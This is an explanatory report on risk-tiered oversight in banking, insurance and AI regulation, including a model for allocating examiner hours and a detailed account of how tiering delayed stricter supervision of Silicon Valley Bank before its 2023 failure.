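# Setting the Intensity of AI Oversight by Risk: Evidence from Banking, Insurance and AI Regulation

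## What tiered oversight is and how it is used for banks, insurers and AI

Tiered oversight means sorting firms, products or systems into classes by the harm they could do, and checking the more dangerous classes more closely. Bank and insurance supervisors have used it for decades. It is now also part of AI laws and the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable AI models.

Agencies use tiered oversight because they have a limited number of examiners and the firms they supervise differ enormously. The United States had just over 5,000 banks at the end of 2020, according to *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a study from the research service of the US Congress. The median bank held about $300 million in assets and the largest more than $3 trillion. Thirteen banks held over 56% of the industry's assets, while the 4,074 banks with less than $1 billion each held 5%.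 If an agency gave every bank the same number of examiner hours, it would spend about four fifths of those hours on the banks holding that 5%, and a bank whose collapse could start a national crisis would get no more time than a small-town lender.

Some of the tools are also too expensive to use everywhere. In a stress test, for example, a supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a severe downturn. Siedlarek and Wang (2026) point out in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* that these tests have large fixed costs for both the supervisor and the bank, and may be less beneficial at small banks.

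A *tier* is a class of firms, models or systems that face the same duties and the same level of oversight. *Tier assignment* is deciding which tier a firm or model belongs to, no matter who decides. Nobody can measure risk directly, so overseers sort by a *proxy*, something they can measure and expect to rise and fall with risk, such as a bank's assets or the computing power used to train an AI model. The *threshold* is the value of the proxy at which a firm or model enters a higher tier.

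Thresholds are inherently crude. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most risks rise gradually, whereas a threshold creates an abrupt change. Two nearly identical firms can therefore face quite different duties because one is just above the threshold. Rule-makers also tend to base thresholds on what they can count, even where the danger lies elsewhere.

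*Proportionality* is the principle that duties and oversight should be no heavier than the risk warrants. *Oversight intensity* is how much checking a tier gets, including staff hours, the frequency of examinations, access to information and the overseer's readiness to compel change. People mostly invoke proportionality on behalf of small firms. It also requires an agency with a fixed staff to move the hours it saves on the lowest tiers to higher ones, but this gets less attention.

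### Written rules and supervision

Tiers can differ in their written rules, their supervision, or both. Written rules might set a minimum ratio of capital to assets or require a report every quarter. They are public and apply equally to every firm in the tier, and an outsider with a firm's accounts can often tell whether it has met them. *Supervision* is ongoing examination by officials who see a firm's internal information and have discretion to demand changes that no rule specifies. When US bank examiners find a weakness, they commonly issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written demand that management fix it.

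Even within one agency, supervision and rules can use different thresholds. In 2020 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, divided the domestic banks it supervised into four groups, as Labonte and Perkins describe: the few most important to the world's financial system, other banks above $100 billion in assets, banks between $10 billion and $100 billion, and the rest. The rules for large banks had further thresholds at $250 billion and $700 billion. A bank with $120 billion and a bank with $600 billion were therefore in the same supervisory group but faced different rules.

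Some tiers change only supervision, such as how often regulators examine a bank. US regulators normally examine a bank on site every 12 months, but let qualifying small banks go 18 months between examinations. In September, the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026) announced wider eligibility for the longer cycle. *Regulators allow more banks to opt for 18-month exam cycle* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that as many as 188 banks may qualify as a result.

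Supervision depends on discretion, so formal tiers do not determine how examiners treat a bank in practice. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June 2026 that staff had reviewed all outstanding matters requiring attention. She testified that many concerned procedure or paperwork and that others held banks to the practices of much larger and more complex ones, which drew examiners away from material financial risks (Bowman 2026, *Supervision and regulation*). The testimony does not include a count of these cases, and Bowman was arguing for a lighter approach, so it is better evidence that examiners apply large-bank standards to smaller banks than of how often they do so. Daniel Tarullo, then a Federal Reserve governor, was already discussing this concern as "supervisory trickle down" in 2014.

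### The US bank ladder

The best-documented set of tiers is the one for large US banks. A 2018 law and a 2019 rule replaced a single line at $50 billion in assets with four categories, and varying the rules by size in this way goes by the name of *tailoring*. Each step adds to the one below:

- Category IV, from $100 billion: a stress test by the Federal Reserve every two years, and requirements on liquidity, meaning the cash and easily sold assets a bank needs to survive a rush of withdrawals.
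- Category III, from $250 billion: the Federal Reserve's test every year, the bank's own test every other year, tighter liquidity requirements, and a capital ratio that also covers commitments kept off the balance sheet.
- Category II, from $700 billion: both tests every year, stricter liquidity requirements, and capital that must reflect market gains and losses on securities the bank holds available for sale, which smaller banks may leave out.
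- Category I, for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could spread through the world's financial system: extra capital, and a cushion of long-term debt that can absorb losses if the bank fails.

Assets decide the category for most banks, but other measures can put a bank in a stricter one. Northern Trust had only about $150 billion in assets when Labonte and Perkins wrote, but it was in Category II because it had more than $75 billion in cross-border business. A bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets moves up to Category III if it has more than $75 billion in nonbank assets, in off-balance-sheet exposure, or in short-term wholesale funding, which is money from large investors who can withdraw it quickly. Regulators choose the global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) using a score in which size is one of about a dozen indicators. The eight American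 G-SIBs in 2020 were the country's six largest banks and the 11th and 15th largest.

In November 2020, the four categories that make up the top tiers covered only 24 US companies and the American arms of 12 foreign banks. Below $100 billion in assets, Congress and the agencies have added thresholds one law at a time, some under $50 million, for purposes as different as audit requirements and mortgage reporting.

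The figures may soon change. The Federal Reserve plans to raise the size thresholds above which banks face tougher standards and to reorganize its supervision into five regions, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). By December 2026 it was also preparing a proposal to adjust the fixed dollar amounts in its own regulations every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

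### Insurers and AI

Insurance supervisors also take size into account, but with more room for judgment. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which sets global standards, singles out groups that write premiums in at least three jurisdictions, with at least 10% of them from outside the home market, and that have at least $50 billion in assets or $10 billion in annual premiums. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority categorizes each insurer by how much harm its failure could do to policyholders and the financial system. It uses these categories to decide how much staff attention each insurer gets.

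AI has no agreed equivalent of a bank's total assets. Lawmakers and companies sort AI into tiers by at least four criteria, depending partly on which harms they fear. China's rules, for instance, single out services that can sway public opinion (Levy and Perl, 2026, *Bounding the Black Box*). Training compute, in the second row below, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

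| Basis of the tier | Example | Who assigns the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Use | EU AI Act: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk and minimal-risk uses | The provider, in the first instance |
| Training compute | EU AI Act: extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP | The developer estimates and reports; the European Commission can also designate models |
| Company revenue | California's 2025 frontier AI law: more duties for frontier developers with over $500 million a year | The developer, from its accounts |
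| Capability tests | Developers' own safety frameworks: stronger safeguards once a model shows a dangerous ability | The developer |

A frontier developer in the third row is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these tiers differ in their written duties, such as which tests to run and which documents to produce. Ongoing examination from inside the company, as happens at the largest banks, is still rare.

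The last column of the table shows a difference between AI and banking. A bank also supplies the number that determines its category, but it reports its assets on a standard public form under common accounting rules, and examiners can check the form against the bank's books. An AI developer may be the only party that has the relevant number. How well an outsider can check it depends on the measure. Bommasani and colleagues note that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify training compute and that other testers can repeat a safety evaluation, but that the size of the training data may be impossible to observe.

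The measures also become available at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, for its own budget. It can test capabilities only once it has a model, and count users only after release. This timing limits which duties each threshold can usefully trigger. If a law uses the number of users to decide who has duties about handling training data, the developer learns that it has those duties only after training is over.

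### How tiers fail

Three failures recur: the proxy misses the risk, the tier changes too late, and the firm influences its own tier.

Bank supervisors also face the problem of imperfect proxies for risk. Bowman complained to California bankers that defining a large bank as one with $100 billion in assets ignores its activities, business model and risk profile, according to American Banker's *Bowman details regulatory relief agenda for community banks*. The mismatch is worse in AI. Bommasani and colleagues argue against general measures of company size, such as head count, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built hugely influential models. Such measures would overlook some important developers and catch large old firms that are merely trying AI out. Training compute is closer to the technology, but it doesn't measure how widely a model spreads or what people do with it. Bommasani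 and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look.

New duties can take effect late for several reasons. A firm may grow quickly while the official measure averages its size over past quarters. Once it crosses a threshold, it may also have a *transition period* before the new duties apply. Regulators sometimes add delay on purpose. When pandemic deposits enlarged bank balance sheets in 2020, US agencies let banks that had held under $10 billion in assets keep using their end-of-2019 assets for many thresholds until January 2022. This was reasonable if the growth was temporary, but Labonte and Perkins thought it was unclear at the time whether it was.

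Thresholds also become outdated, in different ways for banks and AI. Inflation and economic growth push banks over fixed dollar thresholds even when their risk has not changed, so an old threshold tends to cover too many banks. This complaint is behind the Federal Reserve's current plans. Bank analyst Vivek Juneja estimated that adjusting for economic growth since 2018 would raise the $100 billion threshold to between $140 billion and $150 billion, and the $700 billion threshold to about $1 trillion, Banking Dive reported. A compute threshold can instead cover too few models as it ages, because better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less computing. A model below the threshold today may be able to do what only models above it could do when lawmakers set it.

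Firms can influence their tier by holding down the measured quantity, disputing what counts toward it, or lobbying over where the line goes. Juneja thought US Bancorp had been selling assets and packaging them into securities to delay reaching $700 billion. This is an outsider's reading of the bank's motives, but a plausible one given what changes at that threshold. Avoiding duties is easier under *self-classification*, in which firms assign their own tier, because a firm can simply conclude that the law does not apply to it. Bommasani and colleagues warn that this can lead to widespread non-compliance, citing an earlier New York law on AI.

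Fixing one of these failures can make another worse. Total assets are a poor guide to risk, but they are simple and transparent, and Labonte and Perkins count the limited room for maneuver as a strength. A measure that combines several indicators with some official judgment can follow risk more closely, but it also gives firms more to dispute.

The financial record has one serious limit as a guide to AI. The worst harms that people fear from AI, such as an engineered pandemic, have little or no track record, and experts disagree about how likely they are. Bank failures are better documented. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures US bank deposits, publishes a list of failed banks with estimates of what each failure cost its fund, so researchers can study which tiers the failed banks were in, how closely supervisors had been watching them, and how much the mistakes cost.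 AI also lacks an agreed standard to measure against. Levy and Perl find that no major AI framework sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, whereas aviation engineers work to a limit of one failure per billion hours for critical functions such as flight control. Researchers can check whether AI companies ended up in the tiers that lawmakers intended for them, but it is much harder to test whether those tiers match the danger.

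## Theory: how to divide limited oversight between tiers

An agency with a fixed number of examiners prevents the most harm by spending each extra hour at the firm where it will reduce harm the most. That may not be the firm that poses the largest risk, because a dangerous firm may be hard to improve or may already get so much attention that one more hour changes little.

For any one firm, the value of the next hour is:

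V = L × [p(h) − p(h + 1)]

Here h is the number of hours the firm already gets in a year, p(h) is its chance of failing that year given those hours, and L is the harm its failure would do. The bracket is the fall in that chance from one more hour, so V is the expected harm that the hour prevents. Early hours usually achieve more than later ones, so V falls as a firm gets more hours. The agency divides its hours best when V is the same at every firm that gets any. Economists call this common value the shadow cost of staff time. A firm should get no hours if V for its first hour is below the shadow cost.

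Black and Baldwin (2010) illustrate the rule in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation* with two imaginary companies. Millco has one site and cooperative managers, and spending £5,000 on enforcement cuts its risk from 80 units to 20. Scatterco has many sites and disorganized managers, and the same spending cuts its risk from 90 units to 70. Scatterco is the bigger risk, but the money removes three times as much risk at Millco.

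An agency that always chose the Millcos would teach firms that they can avoid oversight by being difficult. Black and Baldwin therefore want regulators to score a firm's danger separately from how readily it responds, so that passing over a dangerous firm is a deliberate choice. They also concede that regulators often cannot estimate how much risk an intervention will remove, especially when the harm is rare.

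L involves a judgment about which harms matter. The Regulatory Review's *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (2019) points out that "risk-based" can mean different things, so regulators must choose a principle for their decisions. *Driving priorities in risk-based regulation* treats that choice as unavoidably political. An agency that counts only losses to the deposit insurance fund will divide its hours differently from one that also counts lost jobs. Still, an explicit rule is better than habit. In an interview with The Regulatory Review, *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes*, Black recalls a legal services regulator that discovered its staff had spent most of the summer inspecting firms by the seaside.

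### A worked example

Suppose an agency has 100,000 examiner hours a year to supervise 1,045 firms. All the figures in this example are invented. Without supervision, every firm has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. A certain number of hours spent on a firm halves that chance, and each further block of the same size halves it again.

| Group | Firms | Harm if one fails | Hours that halve a firm's chance of failing |
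|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | $16 billion | 2,000 |
| Middle | 40 | $1 billion | 500 |
| Small | 1,000 | $20 million | 20 |

The best division gives each large firm 8,000 hours, each middle firm 1,000 and each small firm 20. The next hour then prevents about $6,900 of expected harm at whichever firm the agency spends it. This division reduces expected harm across the industry to $500 million a year, from $2.8 billion with no supervision. Giving every hour to the five large firms because they are the biggest risks would make them almost perfectly safe, but expected harm would be $1.2 billion a year because the other firms would fail as often as they would with no supervision.

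Now suppose the proxy has misplaced ten of the 40 middle firms, each of which would do $5 billion of harm. The agency knows this but not which ten they are. Its best response is to move hours from both other groups to the whole middle tier, which lowers expected harm only a little, from $700 million under the original division to $660 million. Identifying the ten would lower it more, to about $590 million, because the agency could then give each of them about 2,000 hours.

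Now suppose the ten firms are back at $1 billion, but middle firms tend to fail together. The expected number of failures is the same, so this changes the best division only if joint failures do more damage than the same failures spread over time, for example because no healthy rival is left to take over the customers. If each middle failure therefore costs $4 billion, the middle tier should get nearly two thirds of all hours.

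| Assumption | Hours per large firm | Hours per middle firm | Hours per small firm | Middle tier's share of all hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 40% |
| Ten middle firms misclassified, identity unknown | 7,200 | 1,300 | 12 | 52% |
| Middle firms fail together | 6,400 | 1,600 | 4 | 64% |
| Both | 5,333 | 1,833 | 0 | 73% |

Firms can fail together because they hold similar assets, because investors flee all of them once one is in trouble, or because they depend on the same supplier. In the interview with The Regulatory Review, Black gives cloud computing as an example of such dependence and thinks general-purpose AI models could become another.

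The result depends just as much on how well supervision works. If halving a middle-tier firm's chance of failing took 2,000 hours instead of 500, the middle tier's share in the starting case would drop from 40% to 29%. So the example shows only that an agency which ignores misclassification and joint failure will give the middle tier too little oversight, not that real agencies neglect it.

Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2021) apply the same logic to the Federal Reserve in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*. In their model, supervisors divide a fixed number of hours to minimize the chance of distress across all banks, giving some banks more weight than others. They fitted the model to records of Federal Reserve staff hours and estimated that a 10% larger bank takes only 6% more resources to supervise. Actual hours, however, rise in proportion to bank size. They interpret this as a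 sign that supervisors care disproportionately about failures at large banks.

They also find that because each of the 12 regional Reserve Banks supervises its own district with its own staff, an hour of supervision can reduce distress much more in one district than in another, which raises average distress. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve roughly halved the share of hours it gave to smaller banks. They estimate that this raised risk at small banks by more than it lowered risk at large ones. It could still have been the right choice if the failure of a large bank does enough extra damage.

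### Why firms stop short of a threshold

The example treats firms' sizes as fixed, but firms can respond to a threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a bank crossing $100 billion in assets takes on new duties costing $16 million a year. Staying below its preferred size costs the bank $1 million a year if the gap is $1 billion, $4 million if it is $2 billion, and $16 million if it is $4 billion. A bank that would prefer to have $101 billion can therefore give up $1 million a year to save $16 million. Every bank with a preferred size between $100 billion and $104 billion does better by stopping just below the threshold. This causes bunching, an excess of firms just under the line, which economists have measured at several real thresholds.

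Lawmakers can weaken the incentive by splitting the same duties into four widely spaced steps, each costing a bank $4 million. A bank then holds back only if its preferred size is within $2 billion above a step, compared with $4 billion above the single threshold. The four ranges together cover $8 billion of bank sizes, so if banks are spread evenly by size, twice as many hold back, but by less on average. The agency must also check measurements and settle disputes at four boundaries instead of one.

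Many small costs may also add up to discourage firms from growing, even if they never face a single large barrier. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) quotes this suspicion from a study of Portuguese labor rules.

In Kaplow's model, shrinking to stay exempt is not always bad for society. A firm that does this causes more harm per unit of output, because it no longer follows the rules, but it produces fewer units, so total harm can rise or fall. For a similar reason, higher compliance costs do not automatically justify a higher exemption threshold. Raising the threshold also changes how much firms produce, and exempt firms may attract harmful business that regulated firms would have done more safely.

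The argument that shrinking reduces harm is weaker for AI, because a developer that stops training just under a compute threshold may avoid the extra duties while producing nearly the same model.

### Supervision as a check on the proxy

Bank oversight uses other proxies besides the line between tiers. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo, the former Federal Reserve governor, argues that the main safety rules for banks rely on proxies, which he calls surrogates. An environmental agency can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit, but no agency could enforce a rule that a bank's chance of failure must stay below 1%, because nobody can observe that chance. Rules therefore set required levels for things that officials can observe, such as capital and liquid assets. Choosing those levels also means choosing how much lending society should give up for fewer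 bank failures.

Banks can comply with a surrogate and still defeat its purpose. Early international capital rules required capital against credit lines only if they lasted more than a year, so banks wrote many lines lasting just under a year. Regulators had presumably exempted short lines with a mix of short and long lines in mind, so the new mix was riskier than they intended, even though every bank was following the rule. Tarullo has heard that after regulators began requiring capital against all committed lines, some banks offered formally "uncommitted" lines with informal assurances that they would honor them. Banks do not formally report these lines, so an official needs access to the bank to discover them.

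Tarullo sees this as the distinctive job of supervision. Examiners look for practices that undermine the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve, including careless lending and faulty risk models. They need to be inside the bank because outsiders cannot judge the quality of its loans, and to keep coming back because a bank can move money into a new business very quickly. Tarullo argues that examiners should protect the purpose of an existing rule without quietly making it stricter. Where there is no rule, as with liquidity at banks exempt from the numerical requirements, examiners have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

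If lawmakers free banks in a light tier from a rule, examiners' judgment matters more at those banks. If the agency also examines them less, it loses its check on whether they follow the remaining rules, and its best chance of noticing that a bank assigned by total assets is in the wrong tier. Relaxing either the rules or supervision may be reasonable, but relaxing both at once is much riskier.

AI laws that rely on written duties face the same problem. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to update a metric's value and to replace the metric if it stops working. An agency needs information about the models below a compute threshold to know when the threshold has stopped working.

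Instead of supervising more closely, regulators can use a cruder rule. The leverage ratio requires capital in proportion to total assets, whatever those assets are, so a bank cannot lower the requirement by relabeling them. But it requires as much capital for a short-term government bill as for an unsecured loan to a new business, and most regulators use it only as a backup.

Tarullo is not confident that supervisors can do the job either. Agency leaders struggle to see how well examiners are working, and when they standardize the work to control it, they can discourage the judgment that makes it useful. His argument is a reason to give a lower tier some supervision, but it doesn't establish that more hours will always produce good supervision.

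### What goes wrong in the lowest tier

Black and Baldwin (2012) studied the lowest tiers with four environmental regulators in the United Kingdom and Ireland. *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* treats "low risk" mostly as a statement about an agency's priorities. An agency may label only as many firms high-risk as its staff can handle, but where higher-risk firms pay higher fees, it has a reason to place more firms in higher tiers. Its tier assignments can therefore reflect its budget as well as the risk firms pose.

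The simplest failure is to neglect some firms. Eisenbach (2016) reports that when the Federal Reserve has needed more supervisory hours in a crisis, it has taken them from small banks and left attention to large banks unchanged. Black and Baldwin cite a figure of one inspection every 14.5 years for the average firm under Britain's workplace safety regulator.

Small risks can also add up. A farm that washes a little effluent into a river poses almost no danger, but thousands of farms doing the same can pollute the river badly. An agency that scores each farm separately will rate each one low and may miss the combined pollution. The danger is obvious if the agency scores the practice of washing out milking parlors across all farms. The AI equivalent would be many small deployments that share a flaw.

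Black and Baldwin also separate firms that could do little damage under any management from firms whose risk is low only because their managers control it well. Firms in the second group can become dangerous if their managers are replaced, or grow complacent when inspectors stop coming, so a low score earned through good controls is a poor reason to stop checking those controls.

The agency may not notice the change, because it has cut back the visits that would have revealed it. Field officers at the four regulators told Black and Baldwin that they spotted changes in risk mainly through inspections and regular reports, and that the government's drive to reduce burdens on business was making this harder. Many found fast-changing risks difficult to spot and often learned of them only from complaints, which can reveal visible pollution but are almost useless for pollution that nobody can see.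 These are officers' own accounts, but they identify a benefit of visiting low-tier firms that the allocation formula leaves out, which is that the agency can check whether those firms still belong in that tier.

Random inspections preserve some of this information and take little of the agency's time. In the last row of the worked example, small firms get no hours. With 1% of its time, the agency could inspect 50 randomly chosen small firms every year for 20 hours each. In their earlier article, Black and Baldwin add that inspectors must look beyond the usual scoring system to avoid "model myopia", which means finding only the dangers that the system already covers.

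Agencies can also use checks that others already make. England's Environment Agency used to inspect pig and poultry farms twice a year. Under a scheme that began in 2010, it visits once every three years and relies on annual inspections by companies that already assess farms for large retailers. The agency must still supervise those companies, but it gets new information every year.

### The case for light tiers

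However, Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference. If so, time spent overseeing the lowest tier mostly yields information, and a small sample can provide much of that.

Light tiers also protect small firms from costs that have little to do with their risk. Suppose a reporting system costs $1 million a year at any bank. A bank with $300 million in assets that earns 1% on them makes $3 million, so the system takes a third of its profit. At a bank with $300 billion and the same rate of return, it takes about 0.03%. Two small banks that merge need only one system, so uniform duties encourage mergers, which can create more of the large firms whose failures do the most damage. In *Proportionality in the European Banking Law*, Arrigoni and Restelli describe the concern that compliance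 costs penalize smaller banks and push the market toward concentration.

Economists have made versions of this argument for decades. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modeled lighter requirements for smaller firms and included the administrative costs of both the firm and the agency. An agency that collects detailed reports from every small firm has to pay someone to read them.

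The argument applies much less to capital and liquidity. Arrigoni and Restelli point out that these requirements already grow with the risks a bank takes, so a small bank faces a small requirement without any special tier. They would let small banks use simpler formulas and file shorter reports while keeping the same level of protection against loss. In their view, proportionality does not justify a lower capital standard for small banks, which is a political decision to favor them.

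The same distinction can help regulators design AI tiers. Writing a safety policy or setting up a reporting system costs a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so there is a good case for simplifying these duties in a lower tier. The case is weaker for safeguards whose cost rises with the number of users or the danger of the model, because a small developer with a harmless product would pay little for them anyway.

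## Reports on the 2023 failures of US regional banks

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, three of the thirty largest banks in the United States, failed within eight weeks in the spring of 2023. Regulators had not placed any of them in the top tier, for banks considered important to the world's financial system, yet the government had to step in to calm depositors at other banks. These are the best-documented failures of mid-tier firms under tiered oversight, because several agencies published post-mortems.

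An official post-mortem is a government investigation into why a firm failed and what its supervisors knew and did beforehand. Its main advantage is access to confidential records. Outsiders normally can't see a bank's examination ratings, so they can't tell whether supervisors missed a problem or saw it and did too little. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published Silicon Valley Bank's ratings back to 2017 in a review usually called the Barr report, after Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. In September the Federal Reserve's inspector general published the review that the law requires when a failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in March 2024.

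Hindsight makes the warning signs in post-mortems look clearer than they were. In June 2022, Federal Reserve staff listed the banks with the largest unrealized losses on their bonds relative to capital. SVB was on the list, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, a chapter of the Barr report. But so were smaller banks with higher ratios, and only five US banks failed in 2023.

Agencies also have an interest in how their own conduct looks. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) recorded that Barr described his review as a "self-assessment". He had been in charge of supervision since July 2022, so an account that emphasized his predecessor's policies suited him. Bowman, who now holds the post, voted for the 2019 tailoring rule that the Barr report criticized, and she has since commissioned her own review.

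### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

SVB specialized in start-ups and the funds that invest in them. A start-up typically deposits a large sum from investors and spends it over the next year or two, so SVB's customers deposited far more than they borrowed. Rosengren and Comati (2026), in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, trace the bank's problems to 2009, soon after it passed $10 billion in assets. By 2012 SVB had $22.8 billion in assets, with $12.5 billion in securities and only $8.9 billion in loans. Rosengren is a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston.

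SVB's depositors were unusually likely to withdraw their money in a panic. Federal insurance normally covers $250,000 per depositor, and 94% of SVB's deposits were uninsured. A start-up whose payroll account exceeds that limit has a strong reason to withdraw before others do, while a household with $100,000 is fully insured and can safely wait. Many of SVB's customers also belonged to the same small community and could hear the same rumors. Comati's *Anatomy of a Supervisory Failure* reports that, among banks with $10 billion to $250 billion in assets, SVB was near or above the 99th percentile for uninsured deposits throughout its last decade.

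SVB put much of this money into long-dated bonds, mostly government-backed mortgage securities. These bonds carried almost no risk of default, but they would lose value if interest rates rose. If a bond pays 2% a year for ten years and new bonds start paying 4%, its market price falls by about 16%. A bank can hold the bond until it is repaid in full, but only if depositors keep their money in the bank.

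Accounting rules kept most of these losses out of reported earnings and capital. A bank can label a bond "held to maturity" and keep it on the books at roughly what it paid, even if the price falls. SVB began moving bonds under this label in 2014. By the time it failed, only about a fifth of its securities were still labeled "available for sale", which requires the bank to show market prices on its balance sheet.

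SVB also grew very fast. Comati calculates that its assets rose from $11 billion in early 2009 to $212 billion, while those of other insured banks grew by 70%. Much of SVB's growth came between 2019 and 2021, when it tripled in size, according to Shearman's *The regulatory post mortem reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*. It also bought more bonds while interest rates were near their lowest.

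The Federal Reserve raised rates rapidly in 2022. SVB's bonds lost value, investors put less money into start-ups, and customers withdrew $49 billion more than they deposited that year. The hidden losses on bonds held to maturity eventually exceeded the bank's equity. In March 2023, SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after, according to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published. California's bank regulator closed SVB on March 10.

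Supervisors had seen many of the problems at SVB. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. SVB also reported its bond losses every quarter. The economist Paul Kupiec, speaking with the benefit of hindsight, told the Senate it was "shocking" that examiners did not appreciate them (Kupiec, 2023).

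Their ratings showed little alarm, however. US examiners score a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on six components and overall. From 2017 to 2021 they gave SVB a 1 for liquidity and a 2 for everything else. In August 2022 they downgraded its management and overall scores to 3 and its liquidity score to 2, which is still satisfactory. They never changed its score of 2 for sensitivity to market risk, which covers losses from rising interest rates.

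### How the tiers delayed stricter oversight

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2015, when SVB had about $40 billion, its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged senators to raise the threshold. In testimony that Rosengren and Comati quote, he cited the "low risk profile of our activities and business model". Other regional banks lobbied for the same change, so nobody can say how much difference SVB made. But Becker's statement shows why an overseer should not rely on a firm's own description of its risk.

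The 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion. It also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. Under the 2019 tailoring rule, SVB later fell into Category IV, the least strict of the four categories.

Until 2021, the Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in its program for regional banks, which covers firms with $10 billion to $100 billion in assets. A bank that moves up to the large-bank program gets its own team of examiners, examinations that compare it with similar banks, and more attention from the Board of Governors in Washington. SVB therefore had much of its fastest growth under a program for smaller and simpler banks.

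Averaging slowed the change further, because the $100 billion threshold applies to a bank's average assets over four quarters. If a bank reports $60 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion, $120 billion and $140 billion in successive quarters, its average doesn't pass $100 billion until the fifth quarter. The delay is short for a bank that grows by 5% a year, but it can matter a lot for one that triples in size in two years.

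After the move, SVB went 15 months without new bank ratings, from May 2021 to August 2022. The new duties also arrived one at a time. The Federal Reserve compared them with what SVB would have faced if Congress and the agencies had left the old rules alone:

| Duty | Under the old rules | Under the rules SVB faced |
|---|---|---|
| Capital plan | First due in April 2019 | First due in April 2022 |
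| Stress test by the Federal Reserve | First in 2020, then every year | First in 2024, then every two years |
| Stress tests by the bank itself | Twice a year | None after 2018 |
| Internal test of liquidity | Monthly | Quarterly, from the third quarter of 2022 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Full requirement | A reduced requirement, from late 2023 |
| Plan for winding up the holding company | First due in July 2019 | None |

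The stress test shows the problem best. SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold in 2021 and failed in 2023, a year before its first test by the Federal Reserve. That test would have come too late to influence which bonds SVB bought during the pandemic. Once those bonds had fallen in price, the bank could reduce its exposure only by selling at a loss, and the announcement of such a loss set off the run.

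In June 2021 the Board also approved SVB's purchase of Boston Private, another bank with wealthy customers and large uninsured deposits. Rosengren and Comati argue that the Board should have required a full liquidity stress test as a condition of approval. A merger approval is a natural time to impose the next tier's duties early, because the firm is asking for permission to grow.

### Would the old rules have saved SVB?

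The Barr report includes a counterfactual, an estimate of how SVB would have measured up under the old rules. It depends mostly on the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the cash a bank could raise quickly with the cash it might lose in a bad month:

Liquidity coverage ratio = high-quality liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

A bank passes at 100%. The reduced version multiplies the expected outflows by 70%, so a bank can pass with fewer liquid assets. In February 2023, SVB would have passed the reduced version with 102.5% and failed the full one with 82.6%, which would have left it about $14 billion short. (The two figures do not differ by exactly 70%, probably because liquid assets inside a subsidiary count only up to a limit linked to that subsidiary's own expected outflows.)

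The monthly figures reveal more than the final one. The reduced ratio stayed between 101.8% and 103.1% from March 2022 to February 2023 and showed no sign of trouble. The full ratio was below 100% in every month of that period and fell to 73.2% in September. Under the old rules, supervisors would have had a clear breach to act on about a year before the run, although SVB might have managed its liquidity differently if the full ratio had applied to it.

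Meeting the full ratio would not have given SVB enough liquid assets to cover the run. Its $14 billion shortfall at a ratio of 82.6% implies expected outflows of about $80 billion over 30 days, whereas depositors took or tried to take $140 billion in two days. The stricter rule might still have prevented the run by making SVB safer beforehand. SVB would also have met the full version of a second liquidity requirement, the net stable funding ratio, which measures funding over a year.

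The capital estimate is weaker evidence. Under the old rules, SVB would have had to subtract losses on its available-for-sale bonds from its capital. At the end of 2022, this would have reduced its core capital ratio (its highest-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) from 12.1% to 10.4%, still well above the 7% requirement, which included a buffer. The adjustment also leaves out the bonds held to maturity, where most of the losses were. Rosengren and Comati think that recognizing the smaller losses would have drawn attention to the larger ones. It might also have encouraged SVB to classify even more bonds as held to maturity, which hid their losses.

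Earlier stress tests might not have exposed the danger. The Federal Reserve's main scenarios from 2020 to 2022 combined a severe recession with very low interest rates, which raise the value of bonds. SVB's own tests might have done better, since the old rules required it to consider scenarios specific to its business.

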